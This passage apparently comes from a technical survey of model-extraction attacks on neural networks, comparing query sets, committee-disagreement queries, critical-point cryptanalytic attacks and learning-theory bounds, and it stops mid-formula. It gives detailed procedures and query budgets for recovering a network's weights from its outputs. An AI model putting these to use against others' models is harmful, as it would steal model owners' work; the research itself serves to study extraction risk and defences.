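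Biased noise is equivalent to brightening or darkening the whole image by 0.5 and then adding noise between −0.5 and 0.5. In the second neuron, positive and negative weights cancel, so changing the brightness has no effect. Only the narrower noise remains, and it moves the neuron half as far as noise between −1 and 1 would. The reasoning about pre-activations therefore predicts that biased noise will do worse for such a neuron.

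In practice the weights won't sum to exactly zero. If they were independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, their sum would typically be around 1.4 in size and the shift around 0.7. The typical movement, counting both shift and spread, would then be 0.81 for either kind of noise. So biased noise has an advantage only for neurons whose weights are clearly skewed positive or negative. When Beiser and colleagues measured their target's pre-activations, biased noise varied them more than symmetric noise did, which suggests that many of the target's neurons have such weights.

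### Ten query sets for one target

All results below are for the target with 512 hidden neurons. Rotations, flips and noise were added to the 60,000 digits as extra images, except in the rows that start from the three-by-three grids of digit patches.

| Query set | Queries | Recovered size ÷ target's size | Average cosine distance | Largest cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 0.16 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
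| Digits, random rotations | 180,000 | 1.04 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| Digits, horizontal and vertical flips | 180,000 | 1.02 | 0.0196 | 0.874 |
| Digits, noise −1 to 1 | 180,000 | 0.41 | 0.504 | 0.892 |
| Digits, biased noise up to 0.5 | 180,000 | 1.00 | 0.358 | 0.877 |
| Digits, biased noise up to 1 | 180,000 | 1.00 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Digits, biased noise up to 2 | 180,000 | 1.00 | 0.0151 | 0.870 |
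| Grids | 180,000 | 1.08 | 0.0053 | 0.577 |
| Grids, noise −1 to 1 | 180,000 | 0.64 | 0.324 | 0.876 |
| Grids, biased noise up to 1 | 180,000 | 1.00 | 0.0000097 | 0.00020 |

Digits with biased noise up to 1 recovered every neuron, with an average angle of about 0.013 degrees, roughly 1/90 of the 1.2 degrees that Martinelli and colleagues reported for their 256-neuron target. The output weights matched about as closely. Grids with biased noise also worked, with an average angle of a quarter of a degree and a worst case of about one degree.

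Rotations cut the average distance 40-fold, although Beiser and colleagues write that standard augmentations bring "little to no improvement". An average of 0.0175 over 512 neurons could come from as few as 11 neurons being as far off as the worst one and the rest being exact. In that case, rotations and flips would have recovered most of the target. They still failed at weight recovery, because a network with 11 wrong neurons computes a different function.

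The explanation based on pre-activations also doesn't easily account for the success of flips. In Beiser and colleagues' histograms, flipping the digits made the pre-activations slightly more concentrated rather than more spread out. Flips tripled the number of queries, bringing the total to 4.4 returned numbers per weight. So part of the improvement over plain digits probably came from having more distinct images, regardless of their effect on the pre-activations.

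The number of queries can't be the only factor either, because queries made of noise between −1 and 1 also returned 4.4 numbers per weight and failed. Substitutes trained on plain digits fitted the answers and went wrong elsewhere, but those trained on symmetric noise didn't fit the answers well, which is a training failure. In Grohs and Trödler's theorem, an input with symmetric noise is as good as one with biased noise, because either kind spreads the queries over a solid region. But the theorem assumes exact answers and doesn't cover whether training can fit them. Adding symmetric noise to grids made the result worse, raising the average distance from 0.0053 to 0.324.

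The width of the noise mattered a great deal. Beiser and colleagues chose noise up to 1 because the pixel values have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling. In the illustrative neuron with lopsided weights, noise up to 0.5 would shift the pre-activation by 3.92, and noise up to 2 would shift it by 15.68, usually past the bend and onto the flat or straight part. This fits their view that the change should be neither too small nor too large. The size of the recovered network is a poor check of the noise width. With noise up to 0.5, the clustering kept the right number of neurons, but their average distance from the target's was 0.358.

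The table doesn't separate the effects of brightness and noise, because no row changes the brightness without adding noise, or adds noise between −0.5 and 0.5 without changing the brightness. It also has no row for noise without an image underneath, which Goldfeder and colleagues used. The result for biased noise up to 1 is hard to explain by brightness alone, since the largest distance indicates that all 512 neurons were recovered almost exactly, including any whose weights nearly cancel.

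### Starting from 5,000 images

A copier may have far fewer images than MNIST provides. Beiser and colleagues therefore trained targets with 4 to 512 hidden neurons on 5,000 digits and built every query set from the same digits.

| Query set | Queries | Largest target recovered | Its weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 digits | 5,000 | 32 neurons | 25,450 |
| Digits with biased noise | 180,000 | 256 neurons | 203,530 |
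| Grids with biased noise | 180,000 | 512 neurons | 407,050 |

The biased noise that worked for the 512-neuron target with 60,000 digits failed with 5,000. Beiser and colleagues think that so many noisy versions of so few digits add little information. For the illustrative lopsided neuron, nearly all 36 queries made from each digit would produce a pre-activation close to one of two values. Grids avoid this because 5,000 digits can fill nine positions in 5,000⁹ ≈ 2 × 10³³ ways. For the last row, Beiser and colleagues made 60,000 grids and added a brighter and a darker noisy copy of each.

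The paper reports recovering networks with up to 100 times more parameters than training data points. The actual ratio is about 81, from 407,050 parameters and 5,000 data points, and it compares the target with the images the copier started from, not with the queries. There were 2.3 weights per query, and each query returned ten logits, so the copier received 4.4 numbers for every weight. The paper shows that a copier with only 5,000 digits could make informative enough queries. It does not show that the 50,000 logits for those digits would determine 407,050 weights.

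All these query sets are non-adaptive, because the rotations, the noise and the choice of patches depend only on the images and on random numbers. Choosing the noise width by trial and error could make the queries adaptive, though. If a copier queried with noise up to 0.5, saw a poor result and then tried noise up to 1, the second round of queries would depend on the answers to the first. To stay non-adaptive, the copier could send the sets for all three widths at once, along with the FashionMNIST pictures, and keep the substitutes that did best on the clothing. With 60,000 plain digits common to the three sets, that would take 480,000 queries.

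### How far the result reaches

Every target in these experiments had one hidden layer, used the function g and classified MNIST digits. Beiser and colleagues chose g for simplicity and numerical accuracy. A ReLU neuron would be harder to copy, because it is linear on either side of its kink. Moving every neuron across its bend isn't enough to copy the target, because one substitute neuron can imitate two target neurons if the queries always move both together.

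A second hidden layer would make the queries harder to design, because the copier could change that layer's inputs only through the first layer. Brightening an image may change the first layer's outputs in any direction. Martinelli and colleagues did recover a three-layer MNIST network from plain digits, but its layers had only 30 neurons each.

The copier also has to read the logits, and the target has to accept inputs that aren't real images. Noise between −1 and 0 gives black pixels negative values, which an ordinary image file can't represent, so a service that takes only image files would cut those values off at zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST images, limited the pixels to the valid range and trained new networks on the result. When the noise amplitude was close to 1, the number of independent equations came close to the maximum. Valid noisy images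 may therefore be enough, though those networks were trained on noisy images and the targets in Beiser and colleagues' experiments were not.

Beiser and colleagues describe their results as strictly empirical, and their main table covers only one target network. So it is unclear how often biased noise would work on another 512-neuron network, or whether noise up to 1 would still be the right choice for images with a different range of pixel values.

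## What do proofs say about learning a network from examples that were not chosen?

Beiser and colleagues recovered their 512-neuron target with inputs that they had designed in advance, but not with plain digits. Learning theorists separate these cases too, and their theorems about copying networks fall into three settings:

- Random examples: the inputs come from some distribution, such as natural images or independent Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers, and the copier has no say in them.
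- Designed inputs: the copier builds the inputs, but builds them all before seeing an answer.
- Adaptive inputs: the copier can base each input on earlier answers.

Random examples and inputs designed in advance are both non-adaptive. Many theorems compare a copier who gets random examples with one who may query anything at any time, so a proof that queries help doesn't by itself show that adaptivity helps.

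A parity function takes d bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. A copier that designs its inputs can find the subset with d queries, because the input whose only 1 is at bit i shows whether bit i is in the subset. With random examples, each answer gives one linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than d of them usually determine the subset, but gradient descent on the same examples fails badly.

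### Learning from averages

Theorists study gradient descent through an idealisation called the statistical query algorithm, which has no access to individual examples. The algorithm picks a function ψ(x, T(x)) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average of ψ over the input distribution. Despite the name, a statistical query does not send an input to the target.

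Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average. For the squared error, the derivative with respect to a substitute's weight w is

2 E[S(x) ∂S(x)/∂w] − 2 E[T(x) ∂S(x)/∂w]

where E is the average over inputs. Only the second term involves the target, and it is the correlation between the target's answers and a function that the copier can compute. A copier with Q stored examples can estimate such an average to within about 1/√Q, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million examples.

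This approach fails on parities because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero when outputs are written as 1 and −1. The squared correlations of any one ψ with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, which means at most 1/τ² of the parities have a correlation with ψ above τ. The copier can receive the answer 0 repeatedly, and each 0 rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With d = 50 and τ = 0.001, that is a million out of 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so the copier may need about a billion averages. Solving the equations instead would take little more than 50 examples.

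A statistical query lower bound therefore limits only a family of methods, and the examples may still contain enough information to learn the network. The bound is also only a guide to real gradient descent, because a copier with a stored query set reuses the same exact answers at every step, whereas the statistical query model allows only noisy averages over the whole distribution.

### Random deep networks

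*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of argument to networks with random Gaussian weights. The networks have n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n neurons in every hidden layer. The activation is the sign function, so every neuron also returns 1 or −1.

The proof follows a pair of inputs through the layers. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs' values at one layer, the expected cosine at the next is (2/π) arcsin c. In a very wide network, a cosine of 0.9 falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten. Even similar inputs end up with nearly unrelated values, so no fixed function correlates noticeably with the network's output.

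A statistical query returns an average over examples, accurate to within a set tolerance. Das and colleagues prove that if a copier makes p such queries with tolerance 1/r and wants an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/q on a yes-or-no output, then p · max(r, q)² must grow exponentially with the depth h. The bound counts averages and their precision, not inputs sent to the target. But a tolerance of 1/r takes about r² examples, so a copier who takes a moderate number of gradient steps and wants a worthwhile accuracy needs exponentially many examples. The bound is nearly tight, because a linear function already beats guessing by an amount that shrinks exponentially with depth.

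The proof covers only sign activations, and Das and colleagues leave the ReLU case as a conjecture. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) points out this restriction and proves its own bound, also exponential in depth, for randomly initialised networks.

Das and colleagues' experiments were in effect attempts to copy a network from random noise and hard labels. They queried each target with 10 million uniformly random inputs of 512 numbers and trained a substitute with the same architecture. The targets had 50 neurons per layer and 2 to 20 layers. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For ReLU, sigmoid and sign targets, the area was near 1 for shallow networks and fell to 0.5 for deep ones. It stayed high to the greatest depth for sigmoid targets, at 0.95 with 11 layers, and then dropped abruptly. Making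 the substitute up to twice as wide did not help. The conjecture about ReLU at least agrees with these results from gradient descent.

### One and two hidden layers

*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) constructs a family of small one-hidden-layer networks that are exactly uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian inputs and play the same role as the parities. Gradient descent on the squared error cannot reach a small test error on this family in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). The result holds for ReLU and sigmoid activations. If the target returns only a class, the bound extends to every statistical query algorithm.

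Such broad bounds are harder to prove when the target returns exact real numbers, because ψ can then use the exact output. Suppose any two networks in a family differ on almost every input, so that one exact output identifies the network. A copier with unlimited computing power could give each network a binary index and request the average of each digit of the target's index in turn. Vempala and Wilmes showed in 2019 that a "cheating" algorithm exists for every family of this kind, and many researchers concluded that no general statistical query bound was possible for noise-free networks.

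Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, avoided the obstacle by using ReLU networks that agree with one another on a substantial share of inputs. They adapted Daniely and Vardi's 2021 method for turning a hard-to-learn function of bits into a hard-to-learn network with Gaussian inputs.

1. Start from a parity on d random bits, which statistical queries cannot learn efficiently.
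2. Replace the bits with d Gaussian numbers z, and let the sign of each stand for a bit. A ReLU network with moderate weights cannot jump from 0 to 1, but it can climb steeply between them, so it reads each bit correctly unless zᵢ is close to zero.
3. Add a detector, bad(z), that is large whenever some zᵢ is too close to zero. The network returns max(0, f(bits) − bad(z)), which is zero wherever the bits are unreliable.
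4. Anyone with random examples of the parity can now make examples of the network. They draw the size of each zᵢ at random, take its sign from the bit, and compute the answer from the parity's value and the detector.

A method that learned the network from Gaussian examples would therefore also learn the parity. Daniely and Vardi's version adds two hidden layers to the original function. For functions such as parities, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues found a detector that needs only one extra layer.

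The first theorem needs no unproven assumption. It shows that any statistical query algorithm that learns these networks to an average squared error of one over some power of d needs either more queries than any power of d or a tolerance smaller than one over any power of d. A second theorem extends the hardness result to every polynomial-time method, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. Learning with rounding is the cryptographic problem of finding a secret list of integers from linear equations whose results have been rounded.

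All the bounds in the next table are for random Gaussian inputs. The 2024 result is from *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

| Source | Hidden layers | Answers | Methods ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 1 | exact | gradient descent on squared error | none |
| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | 1 | with slight Gaussian noise | all polynomial-time methods | continuous learning with errors is hard |
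| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | exact | all polynomial-time methods | local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | 2 | exact | all statistical query algorithms | none |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | 2 | exact | all polynomial-time methods | learning with rounding is hard |

No result in the table rules out every fast method for one hidden layer with exact answers, and in 2022 it was an open question whether a fast method exists. The best general method known then took time k^poly(k/ε) · poly(d) for k hidden neurons and target error ε, which is feasible for a handful of neurons but not for hundreds.

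### Designed inputs can be enough

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, gave a polynomial-time method for learning any ReLU network with one hidden layer, including the families that gradient descent fails to learn from random examples. The copier queries the network along a random line through the input space. Where the line crosses a neuron's boundary, the slope of the output changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

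Consider a target with two inputs:

T(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

Along the line x = (t, 0), the network has kinks at t = −0.5 and t = 2. The copier measures the slope at three points, using one query at each point and one a small step away in each direction, for nine queries in all.

| Place | Slope in x₁ and x₂ | Constant term |
|---|---|---|
| t = −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| t = 1 | 2, −1 | 1 |
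| t = 3 | 1, −2 | 3 |

The second row minus the first gives 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, the first neuron. The third minus the second gives −x₁ − x₂ + 2, the second neuron with its signs reversed. The third minus the first gives a false candidate that matches no neuron in the network. The copier keeps all the candidates, adds a linear term to correct reversed signs, and finds the output weights by linear regression on random Gaussian inputs, which can give the false candidate a weight of zero.

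The procedure of Chen, Klivans and Meka never has to wait for an answer before choosing its next query. Given upper bounds on the number of neurons and the size of their weights, the copier can choose the line, the evenly spaced places, the small steps and the Gaussian inputs beforehand. So although they present their result as a gap between learning from random examples and learning from queries, the gap is between random and designed inputs, both of which are non-adaptive.

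The number of queries is polynomial in the input dimension, the number of neurons, the bounds on the weights and 1/ε. If several neurons have almost the same boundary, their kinks may be too close together for the grid to separate. Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that a much smaller network can replace such a cluster with little error. The copy then matches the target's behaviour on average over Gaussian inputs, but doesn't recover the target's weights.

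They also explain why a grid is sometimes the best anyone can do. Their example is a narrow ReLU bump, like the ones that Jagielski and colleagues combined into networks that are zero almost everywhere. The slope is zero everywhere outside the bump, so it can't guide a binary search. Finding a bump of width δ therefore takes about 1/δ queries, whether or not the queries are adaptive.

### Multi-head attention

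Kim and Kim (2026) state in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that they fix every query before any answer arrives. Their target is an attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Its input is a sequence of tokens, each a vector of d numbers. Each of the layer's H heads gives token x the weight exp(xᵀWq), where q is the last token. The head then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of v·x. The copier sees only the sum of the heads' outputs and tries to recover each head's matrix W and vector v.

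The copier sends a sequence made of one altered token, q + u, followed by m copies of q. Subtracting the answer for q alone leaves

R(m) = Σₕ cₕ rₕ / (m + rₕ)

where rₕ = exp(uᵀWₕq) and cₕ = u·vₕ. With one head, two values of m are enough. If R(1) = 1.5 and R(2) = 1.2, then 1.5(1 + r) = 1.2(2 + r), so r = 3 and c = 2. With H heads, 2H values of m determine all the r and c, but not which head has the same label in the next set of queries. Queries with sums such as u₁ + u₂ settle that, because uᵀWq for the sum must equal the total of the two separate values for the same head.

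The method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. A layer with eight heads and 64-number tokens has 33,280 unknowns and takes 131,057 queries. With probability 1, the method recovers the heads, though not their order, after merging any that have the same W. For comparison, Kim and Kim cite a 2025 method by Chen and Li that predicts a multi-head layer's output from random examples. Its running time is (dN)^O(H³) for sequences of N tokens, with the number of heads cubed in the exponent.

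Kim and Kim's method is very sensitive to rounding. Every test succeeded with answers to 180 digits. When they rounded the answers to ordinary double precision, about 16 digits, and kept everything else exact, they recovered the layer to within an error of 0.01 in 99 of 100 runs with two heads and three-number tokens. They reached this accuracy in only 1 of 100 runs with four heads and in none with eight. The copier must also send arbitrary vectors, whereas a text service accepts only tokens from its vocabulary.

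### Random points that work for a whole class

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, recover weights from random points and small steps around them. They treat targets of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(aᵢ · x)

with m terms, where the functions gᵢ are unknown too. A network with one hidden layer and one output has this form. They require m to be at most the input dimension d, the weight vectors aᵢ to be linearly independent, and each gᵢ to have three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Two matrices built from the target's first and second derivatives must also have rank m, so that the derivatives at random points reveal every direction.

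The copier first draws M random points on the unit sphere and estimates the gradient at each with d + 1 queries. Every gradient is a combination of the aᵢ, so together the gradients reveal the m-dimensional space that contains the weights. Within that space, the copier estimates second derivatives at M more points, with (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 queries each. The matrix of second derivatives is Σᵢ gᵢ″(aᵢ · x) aᵢaᵢᵀ, and the copier finds the weights by searching the span of these matrices for ones of rank 1. The total is

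M [(d + 1) + (m + 1)(m + 2)/2]

queries, and the weights come out up to sign. The probability of failure is at most m exp(−cM/m²), with a constant c that depends on the target, so the guarantee needs M to grow somewhat faster than m². More points make success likelier but not more accurate. Accuracy depends on the size of the small steps, and with rounded answers the steps can't be too small.

Fornasier and colleagues call the points universal because they draw them without reference to the particular target. But when m is smaller than d, the method has two rounds, because the second batch lies in a space that the copier estimates from the first batch's answers. A strictly non-adaptive copier could measure second derivatives in all d dimensions and project them afterwards. For d = 784, that takes 308,505 queries per point. If m is 30, the two-round method needs 496 per point, plus 785 for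 the gradient.

Fornasier and colleagues also treat random examples whose distribution the copier knows, and allow noise in the answers. For Gaussian inputs, the average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, equals the average matrix of second derivatives. This gives second-derivative information without small steps, but a single average can be zero, as it is for tanh neurons without biases, so they use many differently weighted averages. These are essentially statistical queries, and they succeed because the conditions on the target exclude the hard families. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) extends the approach to a second hidden layer with polynomially many samples, and *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) is aimed at deeper networks, with a number of samples proportional to the size of the network.

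Whether one finite set can identify every network of a given width depends on the activation function. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) proves that no finite set can do so for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons and at least two inputs. For any particular ReLU network with d inputs and m neurons whose boundaries all differ, the paper constructs a set of (2m + 2)md points that separates it from all others of its width, but building the set requires knowing the network. For sigmoid and tanh, the paper gives one set that works for every network of width m, but its size grows exponentially with m. For tanh networks with four neurons and 784 inputs, the set has about 24 million points. Grohs and Trödler later proved that 2P + 1 points are enough for a tanh network with P weights and biases, which is 6,291 points for the same networks, since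 P is 3,145. Neither theorem gives a fast way to compute the weights from the network's answers.

### What adaptive inputs add to the theory

In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) recover networks exactly, whereas Chen, Klivans and Meka only approximate them. Daniely and Granot assume "general position", which rules out coincidences such as two neurons with the same boundary. A parameter δ measures how far the target is from such a coincidence. Among other things, the kinks along each coordinate axis must lie between −1/δ and 1/δ, with consecutive kinks at least δ apart.

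That lets a copier find each kink by binary search, which takes 22 steps per kink when δ = 0.001. The copier then measures the full slope only on either side of each kink, so a target with 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons takes under a million queries in total. A non-adaptive copier would need a fixed grid of about two million points to catch every piece, and would have to measure the full slope at all of them, which takes about 1.6 billion queries for the same target.

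Their second algorithm handles two hidden layers, which they count as three layers. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat throughout the input space, while a second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer one. To work out which layer each kink belongs to, the algorithm follows each boundary across every other boundary and checks whether the kink is still where a flat boundary would put it. The algorithm requires that the first hidden layer have no more neurons than there are inputs and that the output respond to every first-layer neuron. For random weights, the second requirement almost always holds if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

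Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no polynomial-time method can learn every ReLU network above a certain constant depth, even to within a small constant error and with each query chosen after seeing the earlier answers. Their proof hides a pseudorandom function in the network. No efficient observer can distinguish such a function's outputs from coin flips.

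### How much of this applies to trained networks?

The lower bounds for one and two hidden layers concern the hardest networks in a class. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a hidden parity, partly because gradient descent has trouble learning one. Gradient descent found the trained target from a finite set of examples, so a copier with similar data can expect to learn the task. But that argument doesn't extend to the target's individual mistakes, which Stanton and colleagues' substitutes often failed to match.

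The bounds also describe how difficulty grows with size, and most concern very small errors, so they don't conflict with the success of gradient descent on small targets, such as Sandbrink and colleagues' random networks with four hidden neurons. Das and colleagues' result is closer to practice because it is about typical random networks, but training can move a network far from its random start.

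The positive theorems have conditions that real targets may not meet. Daniely and Granot argue that trained networks are probably in general position because training starts from random weights, though they exclude networks pruned afterwards. Even in general position, δ can still be very small, and they warn that limited numerical precision may then spoil the reconstruction.

Where the conditions do hold, the number of queries that guarantees success can be far larger than the number a copier needs. Beiser and colleagues' 512-neuron target has a smooth activation function and fewer neurons than inputs, so each of its logits has the form that Fornasier and colleagues study. Their method needs at least as many random points as neurons, and 512 points would already take about 68 million queries for a single logit. Beiser and colleagues recovered all 512 neurons with 180,000 queries.

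## How much does it help to choose queries in response to earlier answers?

In the earlier example, the target answers "yes" if a number between 0 and 1 is above some cut-off. Ten adaptive queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, locate the cut-off as precisely as 1,023 evenly spaced fixed queries. Each further adaptive query roughly doubles the number of fixed queries needed to match that precision.

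When the target returns numerical answers, adaptive queries can have no advantage over fixed ones. Suppose the target computes 2 max(0, x − 0.3), and the copier knows the form a max(0, x − c) but not the values of a and c. Fixed queries at 0.9 and 1 return 1.2 and 1.4. The slope is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and the line reaches zero at 0.9 − 1.2/2 = 0.3. These two answers determine the target exactly, so an adaptive copier could not do better.

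The two queries are enough only because the bend lies to the left of both. If the slope were 2 and the bend were at 0.95, they would return 0 and 0.1, but a slope of 1 with a bend at 0.9 would give the same answers. An adaptive copier would see the 0 and send a third query at 0.99, where the two candidates give 0.08 and 0.09. A non-adaptive copier has to include that third query from the start, without knowing whether it will matter. Adaptive querying is therefore most useful when the answers are coarse or when the copier cannot guess where the bends are.

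### Querying where the candidates disagree

The midpoint is the best query in the cut-off example because either answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The ideal query for copying a network would likewise rule out half of the networks that fit the answers so far. Finding that query is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, so Goldfeder and colleagues approximate it with a committee of substitutes:

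1. Create several substitutes with the target's architecture, each with its own random starting weights.
2. Draw a batch of random inputs. Keep the substitutes' weights fixed and change the inputs by gradient steps until the substitutes' outputs differ as much as possible.
3. Send these inputs to the target and store the answers.
4. Train every substitute on all the stored answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the substitute with the lowest loss.

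The disagreement between two output vectors u and v is

d(u, v) = Σₖ | uₖ/‖u‖₁ − vₖ/‖v‖₁ |

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. Step 2 maximises the average of d over all pairs of substitutes. Goldfeder and colleagues first tried it without the division, and the gradient steps merely found inputs that made every output larger. For example, the outputs (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) differ by 2 in total, and multiplying both by ten raises the difference to 20 although the substitutes disagree no more than before. With the division, the result is 0.5 in both cases.

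The method fails if the substitutes in the committee are too similar. When Goldfeder and colleagues started every substitute from the target's initial weights plus a little noise, the substitutes disagreed too little to produce useful inputs. Giving only one substitute those weights didn't speed up the recovery, but that substitute was more likely than the others to reach the solution.

A copier can also tell, without seeing the target's weights, whether the method has worked. In every successful run, several substitutes reached the same weights and the loss became very small, often around 10⁻¹⁰. Neither happened in any failed run.

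The method recovered a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs from 550,000 queries, with no weight or bias off by more than about 0.00005. The largest network had 1.6 million weights and biases and took 5.5 million queries. The deepest had five hidden layers and took 3.3 million. The method needs no images, but it requires knowing the architecture and assumes the network was trained in the ordinary way from a standard random start.

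Goldfeder and colleagues report that the method succeeded in at least two-thirds of the runs in each experiment. They used leaky ReLU, which outputs a small fraction of each negative input, because ordinary ReLU neurons can switch off permanently during training. Networks whose layers shrink gradually were the easiest to recover. The method sometimes failed on deep, narrow networks, even though they have far fewer weights.

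### How the committee compares with other query sets

Goldfeder and colleagues tried six other ways of choosing inputs for the network with 128 hidden neurons. One, the expanded set, adds three other collections of small grey images to the MNIST training digits. Two others create new inputs by mixing pixel values from earlier ones and adding a little noise. The "easy" version draws on the inputs that the substitutes fitted best, and the "hard" version on those they fitted worst.

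| Inputs | Queries | Largest error | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training set | 60,000 | 1.06 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Expanded set | 260,000 | 1.35 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Gaussian noise | 550,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Uniform noise, −1 to 1 | 550,000 | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Resampling, easy | 550,000 | 3.3 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Resampling, hard | 550,000 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
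| Committee | 550,000 | 0.000044 | 0.0000035 | 0.0000079 |

The committee's largest error is more than 20,000 times smaller than any other method's. The resampling schemes also adapt, since they depend on how well the substitutes fit earlier answers, but they did no better than noise. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeking out disagreement, not just from reacting to earlier answers.

The committee used nine times as many queries as the training set, so comparing those two rows doesn't separate the effect of the choice of inputs from the effect of their number. The noise and resampling rows used the same number of queries as the committee, so the choice of inputs must explain how their results differ from the committee's. Every row has more equations than unknowns, because the network has 101,770 weights and biases and even 60,000 queries return about six numbers per weight or bias.

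Noise gave a mean first-layer error about nine times smaller than the training set did, but a largest error three times bigger. The training set's high mean is probably due partly to blank pixels, because the digits don't determine the weights from those pixels, whereas noise varies every pixel. The low mean and high maximum for noise suggest that most neurons were nearly right and a few were badly wrong. If the weights of one neuron in 128 were off by 0.5 on average and the rest were exact, the mean error would be about 0.004. The paper doesn't report errors by neuron for these rows, but when the committee method itself failed, the mean error usually fell and then levelled off while the largest error stayed high.

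This pattern looks more like training that got stuck than like answers with too little information. Every substitute in the table was the same size as the target, and Martinelli and colleagues had found that such substitutes often get stuck. With substitutes several times as wide, they recovered networks from a fixed set of training images. In their comparison for 128 hidden neurons, Goldfeder and colleagues report a largest error of 0.00018 for Martinelli's method and 0.000054 for their own. Martinelli's method also usually leaves some surplus neurons.

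Fixed sets have also needed fewer queries. Beiser and colleagues recovered a network with 407,050 weights and biases from 180,000 digits and noisy digits, after adding biased noise. The committee method took 2.75 million queries, about 15 times as many, for a network with about 395,000 parameters. The comparison is rough because Beiser and colleagues started from real digits, used a smooth activation function and trained 30 wide substitutes. Goldfeder and colleagues' table shows that adaptive queries can make same-size substitutes work, but it can't establish that weight recovery requires adaptive queries, because they didn't try wide substitutes or biased noise.

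### Searching for the point where a neuron switches

Other methods calculate the weights directly instead of training a substitute. These exact attacks search for critical points, which are inputs where a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is zero. Jagielski and colleagues used such attacks on networks with one hidden layer and fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions.

As in the method of Chen, Klivans and Meka, the copier searches a random line through the input space for the bends where hidden neurons switch. It moves along the line by changing one number, t. For any range of t, the copier measures the network's value and slope at both ends, extends the two straight lines until they cross, and queries the network at the crossing point. If the network's output matches the value where the lines cross, the range contains one bend, located at that point. Otherwise the range contains more bends,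 and the copier splits it and tries again.

Suppose the output along the line is 2 max(0, t − 0.3) + max(0, t − 0.6), with bends at 0.3 and 0.6.

| Range of t | Left end | Right end | Lines cross at | Predicted value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | value 0, slope 0 | value 1.8, slope 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | value 0, slope 0 | value 0.4, slope 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | value 0.4, slope 2 | value 1.8, slope 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

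The first attempt fails, so the copier splits the range at 0.5 and finds both bends. Each range takes at most five queries however precisely the copier wants to locate the bend, whereas binary search needs one more query for each extra binary digit of precision. Numerical answers gave the same advantage in the example with one bend.

The copier then queries near the bend to find the neuron's weights. For example, a neuron that contributes 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) has a critical point at (0, 1). The other neurons are linear near this point, so their contributions cancel in the second difference, f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ) − 2f(x). A step Δ of 0.1 along x₁ gives 0.6, and the same step along x₂ gives 0.3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. A step of 0.1 along both gives 0.3. Weights with the same sign would have given 0.9, so the signs are opposite.

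The copier now knows that the weights are proportional to (2, −1) or (−2, 1), but not which side of the bend is active. To find out, Jagielski and colleagues use the recovered weights to construct an input where every hidden neuron's pre-activation is zero, then move it in a direction that changes only one of those pre-activations. The output changes if the input moves to that neuron's active side and stays the same otherwise.

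The copier needs to know the bend's position before it can choose steps beside it that are small enough that no other neuron switches. A non-adaptive copier has to measure slopes on a fine grid instead, which can take far more queries.

Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.2 million queries to copy an MNIST network with about 100,000 weights, and the copy disagreed with the target on 2 of 10,000 test digits. The statistical query bounds don't apply to this attack because it compares individual answers instead of averaging them.

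#### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a bend may belong to any layer, and the copier controls a second-layer neuron's inputs only through the first layer. Exact attacks therefore work from the first layer upwards. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, give the relation they use at a critical point of a neuron in layer k. For a target with one output, the second difference in a small direction Δ is

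g |A F Δ|

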